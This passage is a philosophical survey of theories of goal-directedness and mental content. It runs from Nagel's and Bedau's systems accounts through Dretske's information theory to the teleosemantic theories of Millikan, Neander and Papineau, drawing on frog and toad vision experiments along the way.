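Only the independence condition separates the thermostat, which has a goal by this test, from the marble, which does not. A marble of a given mass can have only one restoring force acting on it at a given point in the bowl. But a boiler can be off when the room is cold, for example because a thermostat wire is loose. Nagel made a similar point about the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is not connected to the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms.

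But this result depends on taking apart the thermostat but not the bowl. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that shattering the bowl also breaks the link between the marble's displacement and the restoring force. If both systems have to stay intact, the boiler is no more independent of the room's temperature than the force is of the marble's position.

Bedau thinks Nagel left it unclear which variables have to be independent, so he tries out several readings on pendulums, which nobody would say have goals:

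- If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the air temperature changes its length independently of gravity.
- If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet has them.
- If the two forces must also be coordinated, the steel pendulum fails, but so does the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the water.

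He also considers requiring the causal link between disturbance and correction to be indirect. As a counterexample, he describes a pair of linked pendulums with an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band whose length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. These additions make the link indirect without giving the pendulums a goal.

Rosenblueth and colleagues could also exclude the marble on the grounds that its behaviour is passive and so cannot be purposeful. The marble returns using only the energy from the push, whereas the boiler burns fuel. But they class a soaring bird as passive too, because the energy that keeps it up remains outside it, so a vulture gliding towards a carcass would have no goal. And a steel marble in a bowl with a battery-powered magnet under it would count as active, if the battery is part of the system.

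We could also accept that the marble has a goal. Nagel objected that nearly every process would then be goal-directed, which would make the concept superfluous.

In the theory of dynamical systems, the bottom of the bowl is an attractor, a state that the system approaches from a range of other states and then stays in. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, models goals as attractors. In his model, a function assigns each individual a goal at each moment, based on the history of the individual and its environment. The individual moves at random until it reaches its goal state. Butterfield stipulates that it then stays there forever and that the function keeps assigning it the same goal.

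This allows goals to change with experience, but it does not explain what makes a state a goal, because the function specifies in advance which states are goals. Butterfield was trying to formalise ideas of the physicist George Ellis, not to provide that explanation. Ellis's description of feedback refers to a system's "desired state".

If instead every attractor is a goal, then cooling coffee has the goal of reaching room temperature. Faulty systems are also a problem, as Bedau observes of systems theories in general. Suppose a thermostat's contact sticks, so the boiler never stops and the room settles at 30 °C. That temperature is now the attractor, so the broken thermostat would be reaching its goal perfectly. Using entropy to measure how closely a system converges on a state would not by itself solve this problem.

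### What the system would have done

Scheffler's cat did not catch a mouse, but it would have chased one if one had appeared. Tugby thinks that defining goals by what a system would do is probably the best option for anyone who wants to explain them without purposive terms. But he argues that such definitions face the same counterexamples as similar definitions of dispositions, such as fragility.

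On the simplest version, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would persistently pursue and catch a mouse that came out. Now suppose that as soon as a mouse appeared, the owner would offer the cat salmon, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat would not catch the mouse, but it is still waiting for one now. The philosopher C. B. Martin gave a parallel example of a machine that cuts the power to a live wire whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is live before it is touched, although no current would flow through the conductor.

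David Lewis's remedy for dispositions was, roughly, to ask what would happen if the thing kept the internal property underlying the disposition. For the cat, we ask what it would do if its relevant physical and psychological state stayed the same. That excludes the salmon, but other counterexamples remain. Strange shadows might disorientate a hawk so that it misses its prey without any change in its internal state. The philosopher Douglas Ehring imagined a bird of prey that tries to kill but systematically only wounds, and this definition would make wounding its goal. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so by this definition its crouching would be directed at cream too.

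Adding "unless something interferes" to a behavioural definition of a goal does not help. If interference is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the outcome would occur unless it didn't. Listing every possible kind of interference instead could go on indefinitely.

Tugby therefore explores the opposite order of explanation, in which goal-directedness is a real property of a system, a kind of disposition or "power", that explains what the system would do. A power is directed at its effect even if that effect never occurs, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Powers are goal-directed when they belong to complex systems that are also plastic and persistent. Some philosophers go further and attribute a physical kind of intentionality to powers. If they are right, Brentano was wrong to reserve intentionality for minds.

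This account passes the failure test, but it does so by taking directedness as basic. It is also unclear how much plasticity and persistence a power needs to be goal-directed. If the threshold is low, most or even all powers will qualify. Tugby acknowledges that the account may not cover impossible goals, such as drinking from the fountain of youth.

### Fields and markers

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock hold that a goal-directed system is guided from outside, by a larger field that it moves within. For *E. coli*, this field could be the sugar gradient. A cell that strays is still inside the gradient, which continues to affect how it swims, so the field helps explain the cell's persistence. The field also exists now, so the theory does not require a future state to act on the present.

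Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) object in *Mistakes in action* that the same field can have different effects. The worm *C. elegans* feeds on bacteria, but some harmful bacteria smell like food and attract it. After a bad experience, worms learn to avoid the smell. The bacteria around them have not changed, so the difference must be in how the worms respond.

A gravitational field also surrounds the marble and guides it back to the bottom of the bowl. Babcock may accept that the marble is goal-directed, because, according to Tugby, he argues that goal-directedness occurs throughout non-living nature. But the theory then does little to meet the exclusion test. The fountain of youth also could not have had a field that guided Ponce de Leon, because it did not exist.

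Hill and colleagues argue that organisms respond to markers, physical signs of the things that matter to them. For example, platelets, the cell fragments that start a blood clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein they meet when an injury breaks a blood vessel. They cannot detect the injury itself. The sequence is usually a reliable sign of injury, but platelets can also meet it on a fatty plaque inside an artery, where the resulting clot may block the vessel.

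This explains well how a system can have a goal and get things wrong, but it also shows that the system's behaviour may reveal little about what the goal is. Mammals stop eating partly because their stomachs are stretched, often hours before the nutrients reach their tissues. An engineer who studied only this feedback would conclude that the goal was a stretched stomach, whereas Hill and colleagues say it is nutrition. Similarly, the goal of the bacterium that climbs a gradient of useless sugar could be either to reach the sugar or to get nutrition.

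Hill and colleagues can call the clot on the plaque a mistake because they already assume that the goal of clotting is to prevent dangerous blood loss. Their definition of a marker does not supply this goal, since its first clause already refers to something towards which the organism's behaviour is directed for a goal G. They aim to describe goal-directedness before anyone tries to explain it, and do not present the definition as a reduction. They assume from the start that organisms have survival goals.

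### What behaviour leaves out

Preventing blood loss is good for an animal, and Bedau thinks this kind of benefit is at least part of what the marble lacks. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance consists of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and people who use an ordinary marble and bowl to test whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble moves just as it did before but now contributes to a goal, so Bedau concludes that its motion cannot be what makes the difference.

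A systems theorist can reply that the larger system has changed, because the animal uses the marble's position to correct its posture. Bedau answers that belonging to a complex system is not enough, since a solar system can contain many simple equilibrium systems without having a goal. But this shows only that some larger systems don't qualify. A system might qualify if the marble's position controls the muscles that restore the animal's balance. The systems theorist would still have to define that kind of control without once again counting complicated pendulums as goal-directed.

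A more direct reply is that some goals benefit nobody. A torpedo that homes in on the submarine that fired it is still homing. Bedau could answer that such torpedoes usually benefit the people who fire them, but then the torpedo's goal would depend on what torpedoes of its kind usually do for people rather than on its own behaviour.

Bedau also has to explain what a benefit is. He says something is good for a plant only if the plant has interests of its own, independent of what anyone else values, and the thing promotes or forms part of those interests. In this sense, water is good for a plant but not for the vortex in a draining bath, even though the vortex needs a steady supply of water to persist. Bedau leaves it to a theory of value to explain why the plant has interests and the vortex does not.

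If plants have interests because they have goals, the account is circular. Bedau replies that other theories of value would avoid the circle, and that two theories could be informative even if each relied on the other. But two such theories would not explain what directedness consists of.

Okasha notes that even people with clear goals do not always persist, since they sometimes give up or change their minds. He suggests looking instead inside the system, for a state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. A salmon could have a state that represents its stream even after the stream had dried up. But a representation is already about something, so this proposal needs an explanation of how a state inside a salmon comes to be about a stream.

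## Can natural selection give a state a goal and a content?

The simplest suggestion is that a state inside the salmon is about its stream because the stream caused it. Young salmon learn the smell of the water they grow up in, and years later the smell guides them home. Aizawa and Adams (2010), in *Causal theories of mental content*, describe a family of theories based on this idea, in which thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. Causes need no minds or purposes, so this suggestion is not circular. However, it makes it very hard to explain how a state can be wrong.

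### Why correlation is not enough

The American philosopher Fred Dretske worked out a careful version in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Mutual information did not suit him, because it is an average over many signals, and he wanted to know what information a single signal carries. His definition, which Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates, is that a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

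P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows. For example, a petrol gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given its reading, the probability of there being petrol is 1.

Including k, what the receiver already knows, seems to make the definition circular, because knowledge is already about something. Dretske answered that the receiver got this knowledge from earlier signals, to which the same definition applies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a modified definition replaces k with "channel conditions", background facts held fixed, such as the gauge's wiring being intact.

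Dretske had reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 probable that Ava is in the kitchen and 0.91 probable that the kettle is on would carry both pieces of information. But if the two are independent, the probability of both is only 0.83, so the signal would not carry the information that both are true. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals, even if each link were 91% reliable.

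Few real signals are as reliable as Dretske's definition requires. The simplified bacterial sensor that is right nine times out of ten provides 0.53 bits of mutual information, but by that definition it never carries the information that the concentration is rising. In *Probability and information*, Suppes thought the requirement was a mistake, but not one fatal to Dretske's general plan.

Information in Dretske's sense has one of the two marks of intentionality. Suppose all the spheres in a room happen to be plastic, and a nerve cell fires because an object is spherical, but would also have fired if the object had been a glass sphere. The cell then carries the information that the object is spherical but not that it is plastic, so a true report of what the cell carries can become false when one correct description of the object replaces another. Information lacks the other mark, which is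 the capacity to be false. A signal cannot carry the information that there is petrol in a tank if the tank is empty. Dretske accepted this, and said that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

Anyone who wants to explain content by information alone faces what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose that horses cause a certain state in Ava's brain, and so do cows on dark nights. Given the state, it is certain only that there is a horse or a cow on a dark night in front of her, so that is the information the state carries. If Ava takes a cow for a horse at midnight, her state should be wrong, but on this account it is right, because its content is "horse or cow on a dark night". Carnap's proposal had the same fault, since the fox that Karl called a "Hund" became part of what his word meant.

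Lowering the required probability would allow some errors but would make a signal's content depend on how often it is right. Beavers, for instance, slap the water with their tails to warn others of danger. An unnecessary dive does a beaver little harm, while ignoring a predator may get it killed, so the alarm could be useful even if it were usually false. If content depended on probability, an alarm that was usually false would not mean danger.

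Dretske's own solution, in 1981, was that a state's content is the information it came to carry while its owner was learning a concept, perhaps from a teacher who showed her only horses. Later uses of the state can then be false. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that information depends on what would have caused the state during the lessons, not only on what did. If a cow on a dark night would have caused it, the state never carried the information that there was a horse.

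Fodor's alternative, from the late 1980s, was asymmetric dependence. Ava's state means "horse" if horses cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because horses do. Cows on dark nights may also cause the state, but they would stop if horses did. Horses would still cause it if cows stopped because Ava had learned to recognise them in the dark. The main objection is that it is unclear what makes the cow connection depend on the horse connection. The natural explanation is that Ava takes the cow for a horse, but this relies on what her state is about, which the theory is supposed to explain. Without that explanation, the dependence is hard to find, because both animals cause the state through the same dark outline. If horses grew humps, cows might still cause the state when horses no longer did.

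In 1986 Dretske proposed instead that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Things can fail to perform their functions, so a state whose function is to indicate horses can be wrong when a cow causes it. This would solve the problem of error if someone could define functions without mentioning anyone's purposes.

### How natural selection gives things functions

Wright, who distinguished the goal of the plankton's movement from its function, proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if

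(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise. Both are consequences of having a heart, so both satisfy (b). But animals have hearts because hearts pump, not because they thump, so only pumping satisfies (a).

In 1976 the American philosopher Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's formula. A scientist builds a laser that receives chlorine gas through a rubber hose. The hose leaks, and the gas knocks him unconscious before he can mend it. The release of gas is a consequence of the leak, and the leak is still there because it releases gas, which stopped the scientist from mending it. Wright's formula therefore gives the leak the function of releasing gas, but nobody would say that the leak is for anything. The formula also has trouble with malfunction, since a heart that has never pumped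 cannot be there because it pumps.

The selected-effect theory uses a thing's ancestry to solve both problems. Roughly, *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) says that a thing has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists because they did F. Things can also get functions from whatever produces them. A chameleon on a patterned rug may turn a colour that no chameleon has been before. The colour still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it has that function and normally performs it by producing matching colours.

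In 1991, the philosopher Karen Neander defined function more specifically for the parts of organisms. In her definition, a part's function is to have the effect that parts of its type had in the organism's ancestors, where that effect contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Inclusive fitness includes an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own.

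The leak has no function on either definition, because it is not a copy of earlier leaks that released gas. A looser notion of selection might give it a function. Justin Garson argues that selection can happen without copying, as when a brain keeps some of its connections and loses others. Leaks that gas the people who come to mend them also last longer than other leaks, so a theory based on what lasts needs a further condition to exclude them.

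The selected-effect theory explains malfunction without mentioning a mind. *A Modal Theory of Function* treats explaining malfunction as a requirement for any theory of function, and gives the example of a heart that skips a beat. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts that pumped and exists because they did. If an epidemic damaged every heart, they would all be malfunctioning. A trait can even have a function it rarely performs. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, since sperm exist today only because some of their predecessors did so.

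Paul Sheldon Davies objects that the theory does not allow for malfunction. If natural selection favoured hearts that can pump, he argues, then only hearts that can pump belong to the type with this function, so a heart that cannot pump is outside the type and cannot be a faulty member of it. Sullivan-Bissett (2016), in *Malfunction defended*, accepts that historical theories need some adjustment to meet the objection. One solution is to group hearts by their descent rather than by their abilities, which fits Millikan's definition in terms of copies.

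A trait's function also depends on when the selection happened. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that natural selection favoured for flying, but they are not for flying now. Some versions of the theory therefore count only recent selection, including selection that keeps a trait as it is by removing harmful mutations.

On this account, functions depend on the past. Millikan accepts that if an exact double of a person came together by accident, its parts would have no functions, even though its heart pumped just as well. She regards her definition as a scientific account of what functions are, like the definition of water as H₂O, not as an analysis of what people mean by "function". The physician William Harvey could therefore discover the heart's function in the 17th century without knowing about natural selection, just as people could recognise water before they knew any chemistry.

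### From functions to contents

A heart has a function but is not about anything, so functions alone don't explain content. Theories that derive content from functions are called teleosemantic, and they differ over what else a state needs to have content.

Millikan's theory is about signals that pass from a producer to a consumer, where natural selection or learning has adapted the two to each other. They may be separate animals or parts of one animal, such as a frog's visual system and the muscles that shoot out its tongue. When a beaver slaps the water, it produces a signal, and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. The meaning of the splash depends on the past occasions when diving after a splash helped beavers survive, and so helped preserve this response. Diving helped because there was danger nearby, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. If there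 is no danger, the splash misrepresents the situation.

A signal can also have a content that no earlier signal has had. A honeybee that has found nectar runs in a straight line inside the hive while waggling her body. The duration and direction of the run correspond to the distance and direction of the nectar, and other bees use them to find it. Suppose that each second of waggling corresponds to a kilometre. A run of 3.1 seconds then means that nectar is 3.1 kilometres away, even if no bee has ever danced for exactly that long. If the nectar is two kilometres away, the dance is wrong. The dance both describes where the nectar is and directs other bees to fly there, and Millikan allows signals to do both.

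Whyte's theory ran into trouble because he needed a definition of "normal" that was neither statistical nor purposive. For Millikan, a consumer works normally if it works the way its ancestors did on the occasions that increased their numbers. These occasions may have been rare, as with sperm. A consumer succeeds if it has the effect its ancestors had on those occasions. Millikan avoids circularity because these definitions mention only causes, copying and survival.

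Critics have asked whether Millikan's theory puts too much into a signal's content. Diving when it hears a splash would not save a beaver if there were no oxygen to breathe afterwards, but the splash does not mean that there is oxygen. Several interpreters reply on Millikan's behalf that a signal's content includes only conditions specific to that signal, and the oxygen is there whether or not a beaver splashes.

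Neander starts from the producer of a state instead of its consumer. Suppose natural selection favoured a visual system partly because red things caused it to enter a certain state. The system then has the function of entering that state in response to red things, and the state means that something red is present. A grey patch on a green background can look slightly red. If the patch causes the state, the state misrepresents it.

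The visual system also responds to the light that red things reflect, but people see tomatoes, not the light. Neander says that natural selection favoured the response to light because it was a means of responding to the objects, and not the other way round. "Means" is a purposive term, which was a problem for Bogdan's account of goals. Here we can replace it with a causal description: the objects affected the visual system by way of the light, and responding to the objects helped the animal. Neander therefore avoids circularity by appealing to the history of selection, as Millikan does. But she adds that selection could only have favoured responses that earlier systems were capable of, so a sense can't represent something that has no effect on it.

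The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case in which Neander's and Millikan's theories give different answers. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. Those with the mutation enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Neander's theory, the state means that there is something red. On Millikan's, it means something like "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski finds Millikan's answer implausible, because if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, these kimu would eagerly join the snorf. Millikan accepts the result and argues that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. Otherwise, a tortoise could not represent a plant as food, because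 it can't see whether the plant is nutritious.

If the signal inside the bacterium represents anything, then on Millikan's theory it probably means that there is more food in this direction. A cell that climbs a gradient of sugar it cannot use would then be misrepresenting its surroundings. If we extend Neander's theory to bacteria, the signal means that the concentration of certain molecules is rising, so the same cell is making no mistake.

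Neander's theory, on which a state represents the cause it has the function of responding to, cannot explain goals by itself. Ponce de Leon sought the fountain of youth, but the fountain never caused anything, so his mind could not have had the function of responding to it. This is not an objection to the theory, because Neander intended it only for perception. But to explain a goal, we also have to consider what a state brings about.

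### Desires and what they are selected to do

The philosopher David Papineau begins with desires. On his theory, a desire's content is the effect it has the function of producing, which is the effect that explains why natural selection or learning favoured our ability to form desires of that type. Hunger, for example, is a desire for food because it led our ancestors to get food, which made them more likely to survive. Learning can also give a desire its content if getting the desired thing was rewarding in the past.

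Papineau then derives the content of beliefs from the satisfaction of desires, as Ramsey and Whyte did in success semantics. If hunger and a certain belief together make Ava look in the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, since that is what would make her search succeed.

Papineau avoids the circularity that threatened success semantics by defining a desire's content without mentioning true beliefs. True beliefs helped our ancestors satisfy their desires, but we can state what those desires caused without saying what the beliefs were about. So we can keep defining a goal as an outcome that an agent desires, provided that selection explains what a desire is for.

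The definition gives the right result in several of the earlier cases. Wittgenstein's punch ended his desire for an apple, but it was not the goal of that desire, because leading to punches is not what made desires of that type common. An animal that dies of hunger has failed to reach its goal. The marble in the bowl has no goal, because it has no desires and no history of selection. A desire has its history whether or not anyone describes it.

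It is less clear which goal a desire has. Hunger makes an animal move, then eat, then absorb nutrients and eventually leave more offspring, and natural selection favoured it for all of these effects. In 1998 Papineau proposed that the content is the desire's "specific function", the most immediate effect it has when we treat it as a single, unanalysed part of the animal. A heart's specific function, for example, is to pump blood, not to supply the muscles with oxygen, which also requires lungs. This proposal is meant to rule out nutrients and offspring as the content of hunger, but philosophers disagree about whether it settles every case. A similar rule might explain why the goal of the plankton's movement differs from its function, since keeping the light constant is an immediate effect of the movement and escape from predators is a later one.

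Other critics point to desires that selection could not have favoured. Someone may want to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, although nobody's ancestors survived by doing so. People can also want to die, or to change the past. Someone can want a sunny day, but the desire can't help bring one about. Ponce de Leon wanted to find the fountain of youth, but no desire for it has ever led to it.

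Papineau could reply that selection only has to explain some basic desires and beliefs. The concepts in those desires and beliefs would get their contents from them, and people could then combine the concepts in new ways. If Ponce de Leon had the concepts of a fountain and of youth, he could want a fountain of youth even though there had never been one. This would explain impossible goals, which feedback and Tugby's powers could not readily explain. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the reply needs to be worked out in detail to be fully convincing. The theory would need to show how a concept gets its content from basic desires and keeps it in a new combination.

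Papineau's account of belief also has problems. Ava's trip to the fridge depends on her beliefs about both where the fridge is and what is in it. Papineau responds by applying his account to whole sets of beliefs and comparing different sets to find the content of each belief. But even a set of true beliefs does not guarantee success. A person who goes over Niagara Falls in a barrel may be right about the water and the barrel and still die for lack of oxygen, if he has no beliefs about oxygen.

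### Does "selected for" already assume intentionality?

All these theories distinguish between what natural selection favoured a trait for and what merely came with the trait. Fodor's *Against Darwinism* (2008) argues that this distinction reintroduces intentionality.

Suppose that the animals in a population with pumping hearts are the same animals as those with thumping hearts. If natural selection favours the animals whose hearts pump, it also favours the animals whose hearts thump. But it may select hearts for pumping and not for thumping. Replacing one description with the other can therefore make the statement false, as it can with a report of what Oedipus wanted. Fodor concluded that it was circular to explain intentionality by what natural selection selects for, since "I don't suppose that intentionality can explain itself".

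Fodor also argued that nothing could make statements such as "hearts were selected for pumping and not for thumping" true. This statement means that silent hearts would have spread if they had pumped, and that noisy hearts would not have spread if they hadn't. Fodor saw two ways this could be true. The first requires the selector to have something in mind, which natural selection cannot, because it has no mind. His grandmother can: if she breeds zinnias to sell, and the ones that sell best also have the largest roots, she is selecting for price and not for roots, because she cares about price. The second requires a law about which traits do better than others. Fodor doubted that there were any such laws, because being large is an advantage in some circumstances and being small is an advantage in others.

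Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, replies that "selection for" is a causal notion. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if the organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the reason. Sober illustrates the difference with a toy that sorts marbles. Only round marbles can pass through its holes, and all the round marbles in the batch are red. The toy selects red marbles, but it selects them for being round, because their shape lets them through.

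On this view, "selected for" is sensitive to description only because claims about which property caused something are. The marbles that passed through the toy were both round and red, but they passed through because they were round, not because they were red. Chisholm's critics could point out that statements of natural law are similarly sensitive to description, and nobody takes this to show that laws have minds. Fodor accepted that the toy sorts marbles by shape, and said that its mechanism makes this true. Sober answers that nature contains mechanisms too, so a mind or a law is not the only thing that could make such a claim true.

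Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later repeated the argument in a book. They agreed that someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find out which one caused it by trying each separately. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) argues that biologists can do the same with traits. They could compare animals whose hearts pumped silently with animals whose hearts thumped without pumping. When two genes always occur together in nature, researchers can disable each in turn to see which one affects survival. Such experiments reveal a causal difference that existed before any scientist tested for it.

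Sober also thinks that selection has general laws. In 1930 the British statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher explained why most species have about as many males as females. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so in a breeding population of 60 males and 40 females, the females have on average one and a half times as many offspring as the males. If mating is random and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, there will be selection for producing daughters. Sober regards this as a mathematical truth, so some philosophers might not call it a law of nature. But it lets us infer what would happen in populations that have never existed, which is all Fodor's argument required of a law. Selection depends on circumstances, but that doesn't prevent it from having laws. The gravitational force on the Earth also depends on circumstances, namely the positions and masses of many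 other bodies, and there is still a law of gravity.

According to Sober, Fodor later said he had not denied that there are facts about what is selected for, only that there could be a theory of them. This weaker claim does not threaten teleosemantics, which needs only the facts about what caused particular traits to spread.

Sober's reply answers the charge of circularity, but it does not give every trait a single function. The heart's thumping is a side effect, so an experiment could show that it made no difference to survival. Pumping blood and supplying the muscles with oxygen are stages of the same causal process, and both made a difference to survival.

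## Does selection settle what a state is about, and what if there was no selection?

A frog's eye poses the same difficulty as the heart. The fly that a frog snaps up is both food and a small, dark, moving thing. All three descriptions also fitted the targets that kept the frog's ancestors alive, so it is unclear which of them the signal in the frog's brain is about.

### What frogs and toads respond to

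A frog will starve surrounded by food that does not move, but it will leap at almost any small moving object. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded impulses from single optic nerve fibres to find out what the eye sends to the brain. The frog faced the inside of a metal hemisphere, where small magnets held objects that the experimenters moved with a larger magnet outside.

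Lettvin and colleagues found four main kinds of fibre, each responding to a different feature of the scene. One kind responded to small, dark objects with a curved or pointed outline. The fibre did not respond when a dark square slightly wider than the area the fibre covered crossed that area edge first, but it responded well to a corner. Waving a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye had no effect. The fibre responded strongly when the experimenters moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

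*Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* summarises Ewert's experiments with common toads, which began in the early 1960s. Ewert moved black shapes in a circle around a toad, against a white background, and counted how often the toad turned towards them. Within limits, lengthening a shape in its direction of movement made toads treat it as prey, and extending it across that direction had the opposite effect. A stripe therefore attracted toads when it moved lengthwise, like a worm, but not when it moved broadside on. Toads show this preference once they have changed from tadpoles, even if they have never caught prey.

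Ewert found the preference in certain cells of the optic tectum, a midbrain region that receives signals from the eyes, but not in the cells of the retina. In freely moving toads, the firing of such a cell rose sharply just before the toad turned towards a worm-like stripe. When the stripe moved broadside on, the cell fired only once or twice and the toad stayed still. After the experimenters destroyed a neighbouring region that normally inhibits these cells, neither the cells nor the toads distinguished between the two movements. Electrically stimulating the layer containing these cells made toads behave as if prey were present.

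These experiments show which features matter to a toad, but not whether the cell's firing means "food" or "something of this shape, moving this way". Ewert calls the cells prey detectors because their firing measures how likely an object is to fit the toad's category of prey. But he determines what belongs to that category by observing which shapes the toad tries to catch, and these can include a flat black stripe, so his name for the cells is not evidence that they represent food.

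### Fly, food or small dark thing?

What the frog's signal means determines when the frog is wrong. If it means "fly", a frog that snaps at a dangled scrap of meat or a moving black disc has made a mistake. If it means "food", only snapping at the disc is a mistake. If it means "something small, dark and moving", neither is a mistake.

Fodor imagined a place where all flies, and only flies, are small, dark, moving things. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would then be equally useful, so usefulness would not favour either description of the frog's function. Sober's reply to Fodor helps here, because experimenters can separate the two properties even if they always occur together in nature. They can use a black disc to show that the frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement, then feed the frog discs to show that these properties do not nourish it.

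But both properties would still have contributed to selection, at different stages. Natural selection favoured the frog's detector both because it responded to small, dark, moving things and because catching them fed the frog.

Millikan says the frog's signal means "food", because snapping helped the frog's ancestors when there was food in front of them, whether or not it was a fly. Critics reply that snapping at an infected fly would not have helped, nor would snapping at a healthy one with a crow nearby, so they ask why the signal does not mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan answers that the eye could have the function of producing such a specific signal only if something reaching the eye carried information about infections and crows, and nothing does. This may not be enough, because if most flies in the area are healthy,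 the sight of a small, dark, moving thing makes healthy food more likely, just as it makes food more likely.

Neander's answer is that the frog's signal represents "something small, dark and moving". The frog's eye cannot detect nourishment, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. On her theory, a frog that snaps at a black disc has made no mistake. Some philosophers have worried that this leaves no room for error, but the signal is wrong when frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own legs. Neander also argues that her answer fits vision science, in which the visual system represents an object's surface features before any deeper properties that matter for survival.

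Papineau's general formula in *Teleosemantics* (2016) is that if a mechanism responds to a state R with behaviour B, and its specific function is to achieve an end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B will lead to E. The specific function of thirst, for example, is to get water into the body, and it is fulfilled even if a faulty stomach then makes the water useless. A state that guides a thirsty animal therefore represents water, not whatever would help it survive.

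In the frog's case, what the signal means depends on E, the mechanism's end. If the end is to get food into the stomach, the signal means "food". If the end is only to get the target into the mouth, the signal means something like "small thing within reach". Papineau's rule is to choose a component's most immediate effect as E, so the signal's meaning depends on how we divide the frog into parts.

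Other philosophers have suggested "small, dark, moving food", which combines the properties that mattered, and "fly", because belonging to that natural kind explains why the other properties occur together.

Some defenders of teleosemantics think there is no need to choose between these proposals. Dennett regards this indeterminacy as harmless. The philosopher Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that it is more like vagueness than a radical failure of meaning, and that there are good reasons to think it does not extend to human beliefs and desires. The comparison with vagueness is reasonable, since all the proposals agree that the frog's signal is correct when the frog sees a healthy fly and incorrect when there is nothing in front of it. The indeterminacy would also explain why philosophers who agree about the frog's biology still disagree about what its signal means.

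However, this concession matters more in a definition of goals than in a theory of frogs' signals. If a frog swallows a black disc, there may be no fact about whether it has reached its goal. The same would be true of the bacterium that climbs a gradient of a sugar it cannot use, yet the determinacy test requires an answer in that case. A defender could say that simple creatures have only roughly defined goals. A frog that catches nothing has still failed, whichever goal we give it.

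### Near and distant contents

In 1986 Dretske asked how far away a thing can be from the state that represents it. His example was marine bacteria that live without oxygen and contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the Earth's magnetic field slopes downwards towards the north, so following it takes the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may follow its field upwards and die.

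This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria find low oxygen by following the field, so natural selection favoured magnets that indicated both. A second sense would not settle what the bacteria represent. If they also detected light, their internal state might represent "magnetic north or dim light" instead of "less oxygen".

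Dretske's solution was to require learning. Ava can learn that a glint on the table, a rattle in a coat pocket or a bulge under a newspaper is a sign of her keys. If she can go on learning new signs indefinitely, there is no fixed list of signs for her state to be about, so it is about the keys. But requiring learning seems to imply that no inborn sense can misrepresent the world, and toads that have just changed from tadpoles can recognise prey without having learned to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dretske later appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

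On Millikan's theory, the frog's signal is about food and the bacterium's is about low oxygen, because light does not feed frogs and magnetic fields do not protect bacteria from oxygen. Neander's theory gives a different result if extended to the bacteria. She can say that a visual state is about a tomato rather than the light because the tomato affects the eye through the light. But low-oxygen sediment does not produce the Earth's magnetic field, so the bacterium's state would be about the field, and the state would not be mistaken when a bar magnet changes the field's direction.

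Some evidence suggests that cells in a toad's tectum track something about a distant object, not just about its image in the eye. Ewert varied the size and distance of a square moving around a freely moving toad. A square two centimetres wide fills about 5.7 degrees of the toad's view from 20 centimetres away, and about 2.9 degrees from 40. Cells in the retina responded to this angle, but cells in the tectum responded to the square's actual size.

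The philosopher Tyler Burge treats this ability, called perceptual constancy, as a mark of genuine representation. He objects that teleosemantic theories attribute representations to plants and bacteria, where such representations explain nothing. Peter Schulte replied in 2015 that a teleosemantic theory can require constancy for sensory representations. Toads could then have sensory representations, but simple bacteria probably could not, and the bacteria's goals would need an explanation that did not rely on representation.

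### A duplicate with no history

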